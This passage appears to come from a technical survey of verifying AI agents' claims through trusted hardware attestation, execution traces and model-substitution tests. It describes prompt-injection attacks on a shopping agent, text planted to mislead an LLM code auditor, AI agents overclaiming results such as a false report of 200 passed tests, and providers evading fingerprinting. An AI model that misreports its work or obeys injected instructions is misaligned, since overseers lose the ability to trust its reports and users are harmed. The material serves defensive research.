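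The TEE signs the score whether it is good or bad. A toxicity rate of 2.4% means 12 toxic replies to 500 prompts. Whoever relies on the result has to decide whether that rate is acceptable and whether the prompts resemble what the agent will face in use. A chatbot's score on toxic messages is weak evidence about whether a coding agent will report its test results accurately.

### Attested property cards

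A model card might contain more than a safety score, and *Laminator* (2024) introduced a way to attest several of its facts, including those about the training data, the training process and the model's accuracy. A TEE runs each operation and signs a statement of its inputs and outputs. The developer bundles these statements with the TEE manufacturer's certificates. A verifier then checks the bundle and assembles a verified property card.

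That system ran on Intel's SGX and handled classifiers that fit on an ordinary processor. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to language models, using Intel's TDX with an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with its own TEE support. To attest a test result, their system signs hashes of the model, the test data and the score, along with evidence about the GPU. It also hashes the tokenizer, the component that turns text into numbers for the model, because a different tokenizer would give the same weights different input.

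Large datasets posed a problem because they do not fit in the TEE's protected memory. The program has to read records from an ordinary disk, often in random order, and whoever controls the disk could change a record partway through. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record as the program reads it, together with its position in the dataset, and multiply the results:

MSH = h(s₁ ∥ 1) × h(s₂ ∥ 2) × … × h(sₙ ∥ n)

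Here sᵢ is record number i, and the multiplication is modulo a large prime, which keeps the result at a fixed length. The program can read the records in any order and get the same product. But if an attacker swaps two records, each is paired with the wrong number and the product changes.

Attesting an evaluation added between 0.1% and 11% to the running time for three models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. For example, a multiple-choice test of Llama-3.1-8B took 7.93 minutes with attestation and 7.73 without it when the data was in memory, and 8.78 and 7.80 minutes when the data was on disk. The runs without attestation also used a TEE, so these percentages exclude any time the TEE itself added. They still suggest that Schnabl and colleagues' prototype spent most of its time running a language model without a GPU, and little of it hashing and signing.

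### Auditing code that outsiders cannot read

If the provider of the outside security reviewer keeps its agent's harness secret, the software company can confirm that the running program has the digest the provider gave it, but it cannot tell what the program does. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) solves this problem by attaching an audit's findings to the digest.

A public audit program runs in a TEE, reads the private source code S, and signs its verdict together with the hash of S. A public build program, also in a TEE, turns S into the finished program and signs the hash of S together with the finished program's measurement, m_B. Both signed documents also include a digest of the build settings, since different settings could produce a different program from the same source. When the software company connects to the agent, the agent's machine attests the measurement m of the running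 program. The company accepts the verdict if the two documents contain the same source hash and settings digest, and m_B = m.

The company then knows that the running program came from the audited source, although it has seen only digests, the audit's settings and the verdict. A digest is enough to match the documents but gives outsiders no practical way to recover the code. The audit and build programs must be open to inspection, because otherwise the company would have to trust their makers instead of the provider. Imamura also wants a neutral party to host them, because researchers with physical access to the machines have extracted TEE signing keys, and anyone with such a key can forge a verdict.

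His prototype is much smaller than the design. It runs Bandit, a scanner for common security faults, on a Python script inside SGX and signs the result. It does not include the build step or the comparison with a running program.

A scanner detects only the patterns it was written to find, but a customer may care about something broader, such as whether the code contains a backdoor or complies with privacy law. *πCreds* (2026) proposes using a language model in the TEE as the auditor. The customer accepts its findings only if the running service attests to the hash of the audited code. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, compare this with a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Such a proof could show that source code has a property, but not that the service a customer is using runs that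 code.

The weak point is the language model. Its developer might not have trained it to find the fault in question, or the code might contain text written to mislead it. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) makes misleading the model somewhat harder by starting the audit's chain of records from a hash of the files, so a dishonest provider has to plant any such text before the audit begins and cannot adapt it to the auditor's questions. Allen and colleagues still list how reliable these audits are against deliberately deceptive code as an open research question.

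An auditor of this kind can also overclaim, as the agents in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews often did, and running it in a TEE would not prevent that. The TEE would prove which auditor ran and what verdict it gave. To check whether the auditor had read all the code, the customer would need the audit program to record every file the model received.

Imamura points out that a provider can also run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, just as Mittal's attesters could choose flattering benchmarks. He recommends that customers specify the required audit and its settings in advance. A provider could still revise its code until it passes that audit, but this may be harmless if the revisions fix real faults.

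### When the code, model or prompt changes

Changing a file changes its hash, so a statement about the old file doesn't match the new one. The protection therefore depends on which files each kind of evidence covers.

| What the developer changes | Guardrail proof | Score tied to the weights | Audit tied to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guardrail's code | Fails until users accept the new m | Still valid | Fails if the audit covered the guardrail |
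| The model's weights | Still valid | Fails | Still valid |
| The agent's prompt | Still valid | Still valid | Fails if the audit covered the prompt |

The guardrail proof is designed to remain valid after most changes. A developer can replace the entire agent behind the guardrail without changing m, and Jin and colleagues see an advantage in not having to repeat an audit each time. Users learn only that the same guardrail is still checking whatever agent is there now.

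A test score or code audit is no longer valid after any edit to what it covers, even a corrected comment in the source code, and the developer has to run the test again. Chantasantitam and colleagues' method can attest that a new model was made by further training an old one on a particular dataset. This gives a verifier the new model's history, but the old test score still applies only to the old weights.

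A certificate can become invalid even if the developer changes nothing. When a chip maker finds a vulnerability and stops trusting a version of the TEE's firmware, certificates issued under that version fail, and the developer has to repeat the audit and the build on patched machines. If the new build has a different measurement, the developer also has to redeploy the program. A reproducible build avoids the redeployment because it always produces an identical program from the same source.

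Changes outside the hashed files are more dangerous, because the old evidence still passes verification. Imamura gives the example of a shared library on the server that the program loads only at run time. An administrator can replace the library without changing the program's measurement, so the server has to attest the library separately.

A score tied only to a model's weights doesn't cover the prompt, which is probably the most important omission for agents. Sethi and colleagues removed most of one model's dishonest answers with a status-line instruction, without changing its weights. A later edit to the prompt could presumably undo the improvement, but the score would still be valid. Imamura's scheme can also cover configuration files, so a developer could hash the prompt, tool settings and weights together and test the complete agent. The score would then lapse whenever someone edited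 the prompt, so a company that adjusts its prompts every day would have to repeat the test each time.

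## Attesting a whole agent in the cloud

Most agents run on rented servers. One company owns the machine, another trained the model, a third wrote the agent's code, and a fourth runs the tools the agent calls. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a research system that measures all the parts on the server and reports them to the user together.

The simplest way to protect a cloud agent would be to give it its own confidential virtual machine, a TEE that runs a complete operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both provide this. But such a machine took about 18 seconds to start in the researchers' tests, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 on one server. Its launch measurement treats the whole software image as one unit, so a user could not tell from it which model or policy a particular agent used. The protection also covers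 only the processor's own memory, while the model runs on a GPU.

### Many agents in one protected machine

Omega runs many agents in a single confidential virtual machine and separates them with privilege levels, which AMD's processors enforce. The trusted monitor, a small program that contains a software TPM, runs at the highest level. The platform software and the orchestrator run below it. The orchestrator starts the agents, carries their messages and enforces their policies. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level and cannot read the memory of anything above them. They also have no direct network access, so every tool call and message to another agent must pass through the orchestrator.

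The model runs on an NVIDIA H100 in its confidential mode. The GPU has its own attestation, which shows its identity, its firmware version and whether it supports this mode. The virtual machine and the GPU check each other's certificates, agree on a key and encrypt everything that passes between them. The GPU rejects requests that arrive outside this encrypted channel. Without this channel, the machine's operator could read the prompt or alter the weights on their way to the GPU, and the processor's attestation would not show it.

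### Three phases and differential attestation

Omega's attestation starts with platform initialisation. The processor's security hardware measures the trusted monitor before the virtual machine launches. The monitor then loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the platform software. Omega records each of these measurements in the software TPM and compares it with a reference value stored in the monitor. Startup continues only if the two values match. The platform software then checks the GPU's attestation.

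In the second phase, platform attestation, the user sends a nonce, n. Omega creates a temporary public key, k, and asks the processor for a signed report. In simplified form, with m for the measurement of the trusted monitor and g for the GPU's attestation report, it is

report = Sign(m, n ∥ H(g) ∥ H(k))

The hash of g ties this GPU to this virtual machine, so an operator cannot present a genuine GPU's report while using another GPU. The hash of k stops anyone on the network from substituting their own key and reading the conversation. Omega also sends the software TPM's measurements, which cover what loaded after the monitor. The user checks this evidence only once. If everything matches, the user and Omega derive a shared key from k and the user's own key, and use it to encrypt later requests.

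The third phase, agent execution, begins when the user submits a request with a new nonce and a policy. On an application's first run, Omega fetches and measures the agent's code, the model, the agent provider's policy and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for one purpose). It keeps these measurements in protected memory. When the agent finishes, Omega measures only the user's input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these measurements with the stored ones in a report that includes the nonce.

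Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation, because Omega measures only what is new for each report. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds, the agent 1.6 seconds, and the input and output about 0.2 seconds. Attesting everything for each of ten requests would therefore take about 257 seconds. Reusing the first three measurements would reduce the total to about 27.5 seconds. Hashing takes longer for larger files, so the saving would be greater for a model of several hundred gigabytes.

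However, the reused measurements, like a boot record, would not reveal a change made in memory after loading. The privilege levels are supposed to prevent such changes. Omega's threat model assumes that a validated component behaves according to its measurement, and Omega does not try to defend against a later compromise.

### Omega's threat model and tests

Omega assumes an attacker who controls the cloud's hypervisor, host operating system, drivers, network, storage and scheduler. It treats models, adapters, tools and other agents as untrusted until it has measured and authenticated them. It assumes that the processor and GPU work correctly, and excludes physical attacks, attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and attempts to shut the service down.

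Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for ways to break a protocol and can prove that none exist in the model it is given. In this model, the attacker could read, change or drop any message on the network. Tamarin proved that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega instance computed that result for that request with the required components. The proof assumes that the attestation of the processor and the GPU works, and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry from which it fetches components. It covers the protocol's design, not the prototype's code.

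That distinction matters because the prototype lacked two central protections. It did not separate privilege levels, and the researchers evaluated it without the measured startup. They estimated from a separate measurement that switching between privilege levels would add no more than 0.03% to running time. That estimate is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the complete system keeps a hostile agent away from the monitor.

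In the prototype, a new agent started in about a tenth of a second because it did not need its own operating system. On a benchmark of web tasks, each turn took 5% to 20% less time than with a separate confidential virtual machine per agent. Each turn took 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, a lighter and less protected way to separate programs. These times do not include calculating the measurements.

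The security tests compared agents with and without Omega's policies. A policy can list the tools, servers and files an agent may use, restrict the arguments of a call, limit how often the agent makes it, or require the user's consent. In one test, a hidden instruction told a shopping agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs, and the policy limited the agent to one purchase. Five types of attack succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without a policy and in none with one. In one of the five, a hidden instruction changed the amount of a payment, and the 0% result depends on the user noticing the change and refusing.

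Blocking the attacks did not fully restore the agents' work. The researchers also measured how often each model made the correct tool call:

| Model | No attack | Attack, no policy | Attack, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

The policy improved every model's score somewhat, apparently because a refusal prompted the model to try something else. But attestation does not stop a malicious instruction from confusing a model that has read it.

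The researchers also wrote each policy for an attack they already knew. The 0% figures show that the orchestrator enforces its rules, which is an advantage over a rule in a prompt, but they don't show that a customer would have written the right rules. If a customer misspelled a tool's name in a spending limit, Omega could attest that the limit was in force even though it had no effect.

### What Omega could confirm about the 200 tests

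Suppose the software company ran its coding agent on a finished version of Omega and received the same report of 200 passed tests.

Omega could confirm the claim about the model and the code, including any adapter, and show a user that the result came from those components. It could also confirm that the model received the policy and that the rules were applied to each tool call, because the orchestrator applies them from outside the agent. For example, a rule against changing the test files would work like the guardrail described earlier, as long as the agent edits files through a tool.

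Whether Omega could confirm the number of tests depends on how the agent runs them. Omega keeps a tamper-evident log of calls to its own interface and returns the relevant part with the result. If each test is a separate tool call, the log has one entry per test, so a claim of 200 tests after 140 calls would be easy to expose. If one call starts the whole suite, the log has one entry and the count comes from the tool. If the agent runs the tests within its own sandbox, without calling a tool, the log would presumably have no record of them.

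The outcome of the tests is harder to confirm because, as with Sokolov's quote, a false result would still get a valid report. The company would need the test program's own output from a separate server that also attests its software. This seems feasible, since Omega's design allows outside tools to be attested, but it was not tried in Omega's tests with mocked tools. Omega's log of the agent's requests to the model would not establish why the agent ran the tests.

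### Attested inference at large companies

Large companies already offer or have described attested inference, in which a TEE protects the model's computation but not necessarily the rest of the agent. Their main aim is privacy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests from Apple devices. Apple designed it so that a device sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log, and publishes that software for researchers to inspect. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open system for the same purpose. It notes that Google and Anthropic also have TEE-based designs, and says the assurances of Google's Private AI Compute are difficult to verify.

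Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out what such a service can offer. It distinguishes three parties: the model owner, who wants to keep the weights secret; the data owner, who wants to keep prompts and replies secret; and the company that hosts the service. For the data owner, the goal is something like an encrypted conversation that only the model can read. The data owner may also be able to check which program handles the data and where the data goes inside it, but the paper lists this as an optional requirement. Without this check, the data may still be private, but the data owner has to trust the model owner as well as the host.

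As with private agent code, a matching digest helps the user only if someone has audited the source and confirmed that the running program was built from it. A reproducible build is the best way to confirm this, because several parties can compile the source and compare the results. Otherwise, whoever compiles the program could add a function that leaks the data. An attacker could do the same by compromising the machine that compiles it, which the report describes as a lucrative target.

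In the report's reference design, the measured program is a general loader that can decrypt and run different models without itself changing. This is convenient for privacy, since the user's data is equally safe whichever model the loader runs. But the loader's digest does not identify the model, so a user who wanted to know whether the approved model had answered would also need a measurement of the weights, as in Omega.

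Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes the company's early research on such a loader, which is not a product. A server that holds the decryption keys would release them only after the loader had attested its software. The loader would run only programs signed by an internal system that requires review by several engineers. These checks would protect the weights and the data from intruders and individual employees, but Anthropic would still decide, through its key server, which software to trust. Anthropic was also exploring independent key servers, which would let other parties check the code and withhold the keys. The paper mentions that the loader might one day require a safety classifier's signature before running the model, which would be closer to attesting behaviour.

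Anthropic's design also had to work with chips that lacked full support for confidential computing. Until the chips improved, Anthropic planned to rely on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor. According to Jang, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing in October 2025. Jang adds that NVIDIA had begun researching it six years earlier because one customer asked. A company that runs its model on several kinds of chip can therefore offer full hardware attestation to only some users, unless it restricts the service to chips that support it.

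Meta uses attested inference for AI features in WhatsApp. Trail of Bits audited the system and found that the measurement did not cover some configuration data that the host supplies at startup, as described in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). A malicious host could have exploited this gap to read users' messages, and the attestation would still have passed. Users could not have discovered the gap from the attestation report, because it doesn't show what was left unmeasured. Meta has since added a check of the configuration data's signature.

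*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch a private AI cloud by mid-2027. Such a service would let users check who could read their conversation with an agent, but it would give them little evidence about whether the agent's account of its work was true.

### What stands behind the hardware signature

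Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that anyone who stole or broke the chip maker's signing keys could forge a TEE's attestations. The maker also influences what a verifier accepts. Intel, for instance, runs the online service that supplies certificates and other endorsements for checking quotes from its chips. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains that attestation also checks whether the trusted components are at the expected version, so a verifier can reject a genuine machine whose firmware has a known flaw.

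The firmware often comes from the cloud company. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, compares three large clouds. Google publishes the startup firmware for its confidential virtual machines and signs the firmware's measurements, but does not publish the source code. A customer can confirm that the firmware is the one Google intended, but would have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does. On Microsoft's Azure, the processor's launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software beneath the customer's operating system. Microsoft has published this layer's source code, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running copy was built from it.

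*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that maintains the TPM standard, divides a cloud verifier's policy into two parts. One covers the hardware, such as whether an approved vendor made the device and whether it is in the expected data centre, and the other covers whether the software came from an approved source. The cloud operator has the records needed for these checks and its customers mostly don't, so in practice the operator often judges its own machines. It could show customers some of the evidence, such as the vendor's certificate, the serial number and the software version.

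An operator also has a financial interest in its machines passing attestation. The Trusted Computing Group says that one false failure can lead to the rejection of hardware worth millions of dollars, and that large AI computers need almost every component working. It concludes that attestation has to become more reliable. But the same costs could tempt an operator to let doubtful machines pass, so customers have a reason to want a verifier run by someone else.

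### When the cloud company makes the chip

If Intel makes the processor and Google runs the server, Google can't forge an attestation, because it doesn't have Intel's signing key. Intel could sign a false one, but it doesn't run the server or handle the customer's data. To deceive the customer deliberately, the two companies would probably have to cooperate, or one would have to steal from the other. The Trusted Computing Group cites this separation as a reason collusion is less likely.

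Cloud companies increasingly make their own chips, which removes the separation. The company that runs the server also issues the chip's identity and may host the verifier, so it could produce false evidence and approve it without outside help. A customer can still check the chip's serial number, but this shows only that the company has named the same machine it promised.

Amazon's Nitro, which both Jin and colleagues and Schnabl and colleagues used for their prototypes, already depends on one company in this way. Every Nitro attestation has a signature that leads back to Amazon. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes this as the simplest arrangement to verify and says that Amazon openly asks customers to trust it. The post does not count Nitro as a hardware TEE, because Nitro lacks the memory encryption that Intel and AMD provide.

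How much this matters depends on whom the customer suspects. If the software company hires an outside agent to review its code, and that agent runs on Amazon's cloud, the agent's provider has a reason to swap in a cheaper model. Amazon gains little by lying for the provider, so its signature is useful evidence. The signature is much weaker evidence if Amazon supplies the agent, or if a government can compel Amazon to run altered software.

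For those cases, the Trusted Computing Group recommends making the software open to inspection. Cloud customers could share the results of one thorough audit, or the company could publish the programs it runs and record them in a public log. The log prevents the company from secretly running a malicious version and denying it later, but it does not guarantee that anyone reads the programs.

### Physical access

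In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers forged attestations that passed standard verification, as in Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*. According to the Ritual employee's post, Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to withstand. AMD plans no firmware update, and Intel cannot fix the weakness in existing chips through firmware.

This position is defensible for a guarded data centre, where an outsider would have to get past guards and biometric locks and an insider would risk being seen. It is a serious limitation when someone keeps the server on their own premises. In a market where agents vouch for themselves, a dishonest provider with its own hardware has both the motive to forge a report and the physical access to do it, so hardware attestation gives the least protection when the host is the suspect.

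A verifier often can't tell where a machine is. An ordinary Intel quote shows that a genuine chip produced it but does not identify who operates the chip, so a quote from a guarded building can look the same as one from a private laboratory. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft by three Intel employees, defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The owner or the cloud company issues the statement, not Intel. The verifier compares the machine's identifier in the statement with the one in the quote, and if they match, it passes on the owner's name and the signer's identity. The customer's policy then determines whether that owner is acceptable.

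The statement has an expiry date, which matters because the scheme has no built-in way to revoke it. Bronk and colleagues recommend short periods, but Intel's tool will default to five years. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's support forum, announced a first version of the tool that could extract machine identifiers but did not yet produce signed statements. The Ritual employee knew of no equivalent for AMD.

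An ownership statement also only moves the customer's trust to the owner. It would help the software company reject a quote from an unknown building, but would not show that the owner was honest or that its guards did their job. The Proof of Cloud project sends people to confirm that a machine is where its operator claims, to try to avoid relying on the owner's signature. Someone must visit each processor, so this is hard to extend to a large cloud. Other researchers are developing open chips that regenerate their keys from tiny physical variations. Probing would tend to destroy those variations, but the chips are years from production.

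A customer can also use several operators. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* observes that this weakens secrecy, because any one of them could leak the data, but strengthens integrity, because a single honest operator can reveal that another's result is wrong. Random variation between runs complicates the comparison for a language model's replies. The comparison is much easier for the invented billing change, because the company could run the same 200 tests with two unrelated cloud companies. If the tests are deterministic, one forged attestation would not be enough to hide 60 failures.

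## Checking an agent whose model runs on another company's server

Omega can measure an agent's model because the model runs on the same server as the rest of the agent. In many agents, though, the harness sends each prompt to a model on another company's server and receives the reply through an application programming interface (API). Attesting the agent's own machine then provides no evidence about the model that answered. The guardrail system for OpenClaw had this gap because its measurement covered the calls to an outside model but not the model's weights.

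Suppose the outside security reviewer's provider runs the harness, a large AI company supplies the model, and a public database of known software faults serves as a tool. The provider could edit the model's reply before passing it to the software company, or write the whole review without calling the model. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect this, called Verifiable Execution Traces (VET). The paper treats the host, meaning whoever runs the harness, as the main suspect, and cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for money.

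### The identity document and the trace

VET starts from an Agent Identity Document (AID), which has an entry for the model and one for each tool. In a sample document for a trading agent, the model's entry contains:

- the model's name and the web address of its API;
- the hash of a small program that turns the conversation into a web request;
- the hash of another that extracts the text and any tool calls from the response;
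- the proof method, with the public key needed to check the proofs.

The agent's ID is a hash of the whole document, so the host can't change the model's name, a tool or a proof method without changing the ID. Like an A2A agent card, an AID lists what the agent can do, but it also specifies how to check where the agent's output came from. The sample has no separate entry for a system prompt, but a host could presumably commit to one by putting it in the program that builds the request.

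Each output comes with a trace of what the model wrote at every step, which tools it called, and what they returned. Each component has its own prover, which produces evidence that a given input led to a given output, and its own verifier, which checks that evidence. The host collects the proofs, and anyone with the AID can run the verifiers.

Grigor and colleagues prove that the combined check is sound if the proof method for each component is sound. But it resists an attacker only if every one of those methods does. For example, an attacker who can break a TEE can forge the result of a tool that relies on it, even if the proofs for the model are perfect.

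### How to prove what a website replied

A host can't prove what a server replied just by saving a copy. Web connections use an encryption protocol called TLS, in which the server proves its identity and the two sides agree on shared keys. Since the host has the same keys as the server, it could write a false reply and encrypt it exactly as the server would.

A web proof prevents this without any change to the server. It splits the host's side of the connection between the host and a notary. Each holds part of the secret, so neither can complete the session alone. Only the host sees the text. At the end, the notary signs a commitment, a value that fixes the contents of the conversation without revealing them. The host can later disclose some parts and hide others, such as the password for its API account.

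This works only if the notary follows the protocol and keeps its signing key away from the host. Grigor and colleagues used TLSNotary, open software that anyone can run, so a dishonest host might set up its own notary and use it to forge conversations. A customer therefore has to check whose key the AID lists. A public notary run by an independent organisation would be better. Dividing the job among several organisations or running it in a TEE would reduce the risk further.

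### One request from the user to the model and back

With VET, the security review would proceed as follows:

1. The software company gets the reviewer's AID and compares its hash with the ID it agreed to use. This shows that nobody has changed the document.
2. The company sends its billing change, and the harness builds a request to the model. Nothing yet proves that the harness built it correctly.
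3. The harness sends the request in a notarised session. The notary's signature shows that the server at the listed address received this request and returned this response.
4. The response asks for a search of the fault database. The company can confirm this later by running the extraction program named in the AID.
5. The harness queries the database through a relay in an enclave, which signs the query and the result. The enclave's attestation shows which relay program ran. As Allen and colleagues point out, a relay of this kind can establish where data came from, but not that the data is correct.
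6. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model in another notarised session. The model writes the review.
7. The company receives the review with the trace and the proofs. It checks the signatures, confirms that its own code appears in the first request and the database's result in the second, and looks for the review in the final response.

A provider that rewrote the review or invented the database result would fail the last step. But if the provider hides part of a request, the company can't compare that part with the AID without further proof.

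The method helps less with the coding agent's 200 tests, because these run on the host's machine, with no outside server whose reply a notary could witness. As with Omega, the test program would need its own attestation.

### Costs and assumptions

VET can combine several proof methods in one AID. The running times below are Grigor and colleagues' estimates, given as approximate multiples of an ordinary run's time.

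| Method | Suited to | Whom the customer must trust | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web proof | Models and tools behind an API | The notary and the server | 2–5× |
| Enclave as a relay | Models and tools behind an API | The chip maker, the enclave and the server | About 1× |
| Enclave that runs the component | Models and tools on the host's machine | The chip maker and the enclave | 1–1.3× |
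| Several parties repeat the computation | Small programs with identical results each time | A majority of the parties | One full run per party |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Very small models and tools | The cryptography | 100–10,000× |

An enclave relay is quick, but unlike the notary, it handles the prompt and the API password in readable form, so its security has to keep them secret as well as prevent tampering.

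Grigor and colleagues measured both methods on requests of 500 bytes with replies of about a kilobyte.

| Model | Direct call | Enclave relay | Web proof, first message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s (1.9×) |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s (3.3×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s (3.7×) |
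| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s (6.7×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s (7.9×) |

The overhead depends on the length of the conversation rather than the size of the model. The harness sends the entire conversation with every new message, so the amount to notarise grows each time. The abstract describes the overhead as typically under 3×, but by the 32nd message it exceeded that for four of the five models. These multiples use a single short direct call as the baseline, which probably overstates them somewhat. Periodically summarising older messages would limit the overhead. Running the notary in a TEE added about 12% to the total time of a 32-message session.

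The researchers also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, which fetches prices and prediction-market data through an enclave relay and asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade. A decision took 5.8 seconds with a web proof for the model, and 4.2 seconds when the model's replies also went through the relay. They preferred the web proof because it kept the prompt and password secret, and a few seconds hardly matter to an agent that trades only periodically. A few seconds would hardly matter in a code review either.

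A host can still cheat under VET. Models sample their output at random, so the reviewer's provider could request the review three times and pass on the mildest one with valid proofs. VET also doesn't prevent replay of an old review, although that review would match only if the company had sent the same code before. The method would need to be extended to cover agents that run several subagents at once.

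### The server that answered and the model that answered

A web proof shows which server sent a reply, but not which model wrote it. Grigor and colleagues assume that every outside service behaves as its interface specifies, so they take the model's identity for granted. The model's name in the AID is only the name the host puts in its request. If the AI company answered with a cheaper model, every proof in the trace would still pass. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar limit in the credentials that companies issue to running services, which authenticate the container but not its content.

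Proof about the server is still valuable when an agent reaches its model through a middleman. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*. These are unofficial resellers that offer well-known models more cheaply or in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services. They then tested 24 endpoints (individual model offerings) from three of the services with fingerprinting, which sends chosen prompts and compares the replies with those of known models. Eleven failed, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers.

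If the reviewer's AID listed the developer's own address, a web proof would expose a provider that had bought from a reseller instead, but if it listed the reseller, the proof would show only that the reseller had answered. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match with a cheaper model is evidence, but not proof, that the cheaper model answered. They don't extend their figures to the 14 services they didn't test.

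### Testing the replies for a substituted model

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the methods a customer could use to detect a substitute, such as a smaller model or a compressed copy of the right one, and how a provider could evade each method:

- **Asking the model.** Models often gave their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of answers about size or compression were right. Telling a model in its system prompt that it was LLaMA made it much less likely to identify itself correctly.
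- **Classifying the style.** A trained classifier can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. For a model and its compressed copy, it was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.
- **Running a benchmark.** On a large multiple-choice test, compressed copies scored within half a percentage point of the originals. A provider could also recognise the benchmark's questions and send only those to the genuine model.
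- **Comparing many replies statistically.** A method called model equality testing compares replies from the API with replies from a trusted copy. It rarely detected compression in smaller models. It worked better for larger ones, but when the provider substituted the compressed copy in only a fifth of requests, detection fell to the rate of false alarms.
- **Comparing probabilities.** Some APIs report how probable the model considered each word it wrote. This was the most sensitive test, but it requires the model's weights, and providers can simply stop reporting the figures.

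These results date from April 2025, and newer tests do better on some of them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that weakened the earlier statistical tests. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. A test strict enough to catch a substituted model may also flag an honest provider with unusual settings.

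Their method runs the claimed model on the auditor's own machine and calculates how surprising each word of a reply would be to it. If sₜ is the surprise at word t, Hₜ the average surprise the model itself would expect there, and σₜ² the variance, the score for the whole reply is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

A reply from the claimed model should usually have a score, z, near zero. The auditor then finds the single temperature that brings the whole batch's scores closest to zero overall. This cancels most of the effect of the provider's settings, but an occasional reply from another model will still stand out. The auditor counts the replies with z above 3 and flags the provider if there are too many. For long replies from the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 5 out of 200. A provider that substituted another model in 10% of requests would send about 20 replies from that model, and would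 be flagged if six of them scored above 3.

The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest. When 10% of requests went to a substitute model, an audit of 200 requests detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. Model equality testing, as adapted by the same researchers, detected none of the substitutions they tried at that rate. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took a few minutes on a GPU. The prompts are ordinary conversations, code and mathematics, which are harder for a provider to recognise than a published benchmark.

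Mei and colleagues' method still rarely detected the previous Qwen release, served from its developer's own platform, as a substitute. It caught this swap in at most 7% of audits with long replies, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. The test is also designed to let several compressed versions pass, because Mei and colleagues count them as legitimate settings. The method therefore improves on Cai and colleagues' results for swaps between different models, but does not solve the problem of a compressed copy sold as the full model.

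Some checks require the auditor to have the claimed model's weights, which rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) instead builds fingerprints from reference endpoints, and covers models from both families. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies the model behind an agent by which tools it chooses in set situations, and reports telling the models apart in all 630 pairs it compared. That result covers only substituted models, so it doesn't show how often the method would wrongly accuse an honest provider. A determined provider can also prepare for fingerprinting, since *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) shows that it can adapt a weaker model to pass as a stronger one.

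### Evidence from inside the model

A cooperative provider can supply better evidence than the model's replies. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a check for open models that people run on computing power rented from small companies and individuals. The check uses the model's hidden states, the same kind of internal numbers that Xu and colleagues' probe uses.

A platform that connects customers with providers first trains a set of small networks on the hidden states of the model the customer wants. It gives the customer a secret, s, and gives the provider only an encoded form of it. For each prompt x, the provider runs the model, feeds the hidden states and the encoded secret into one of the small networks, and returns the result, z, which takes up about 4 kilobytes. The customer uses a second network, f, to predict a label from z, and a third, y, to calculate the label directly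 from the prompt and the secret. The check passes if the two are close enough:

‖f(z) − y(x, s)‖ < η

The threshold η allows for small errors. Hidden states from a different model usually give a prediction too far from the correct label to pass. Without the secret, a provider could calculate the label and work backwards to a z that would pass. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against a version with no secret.

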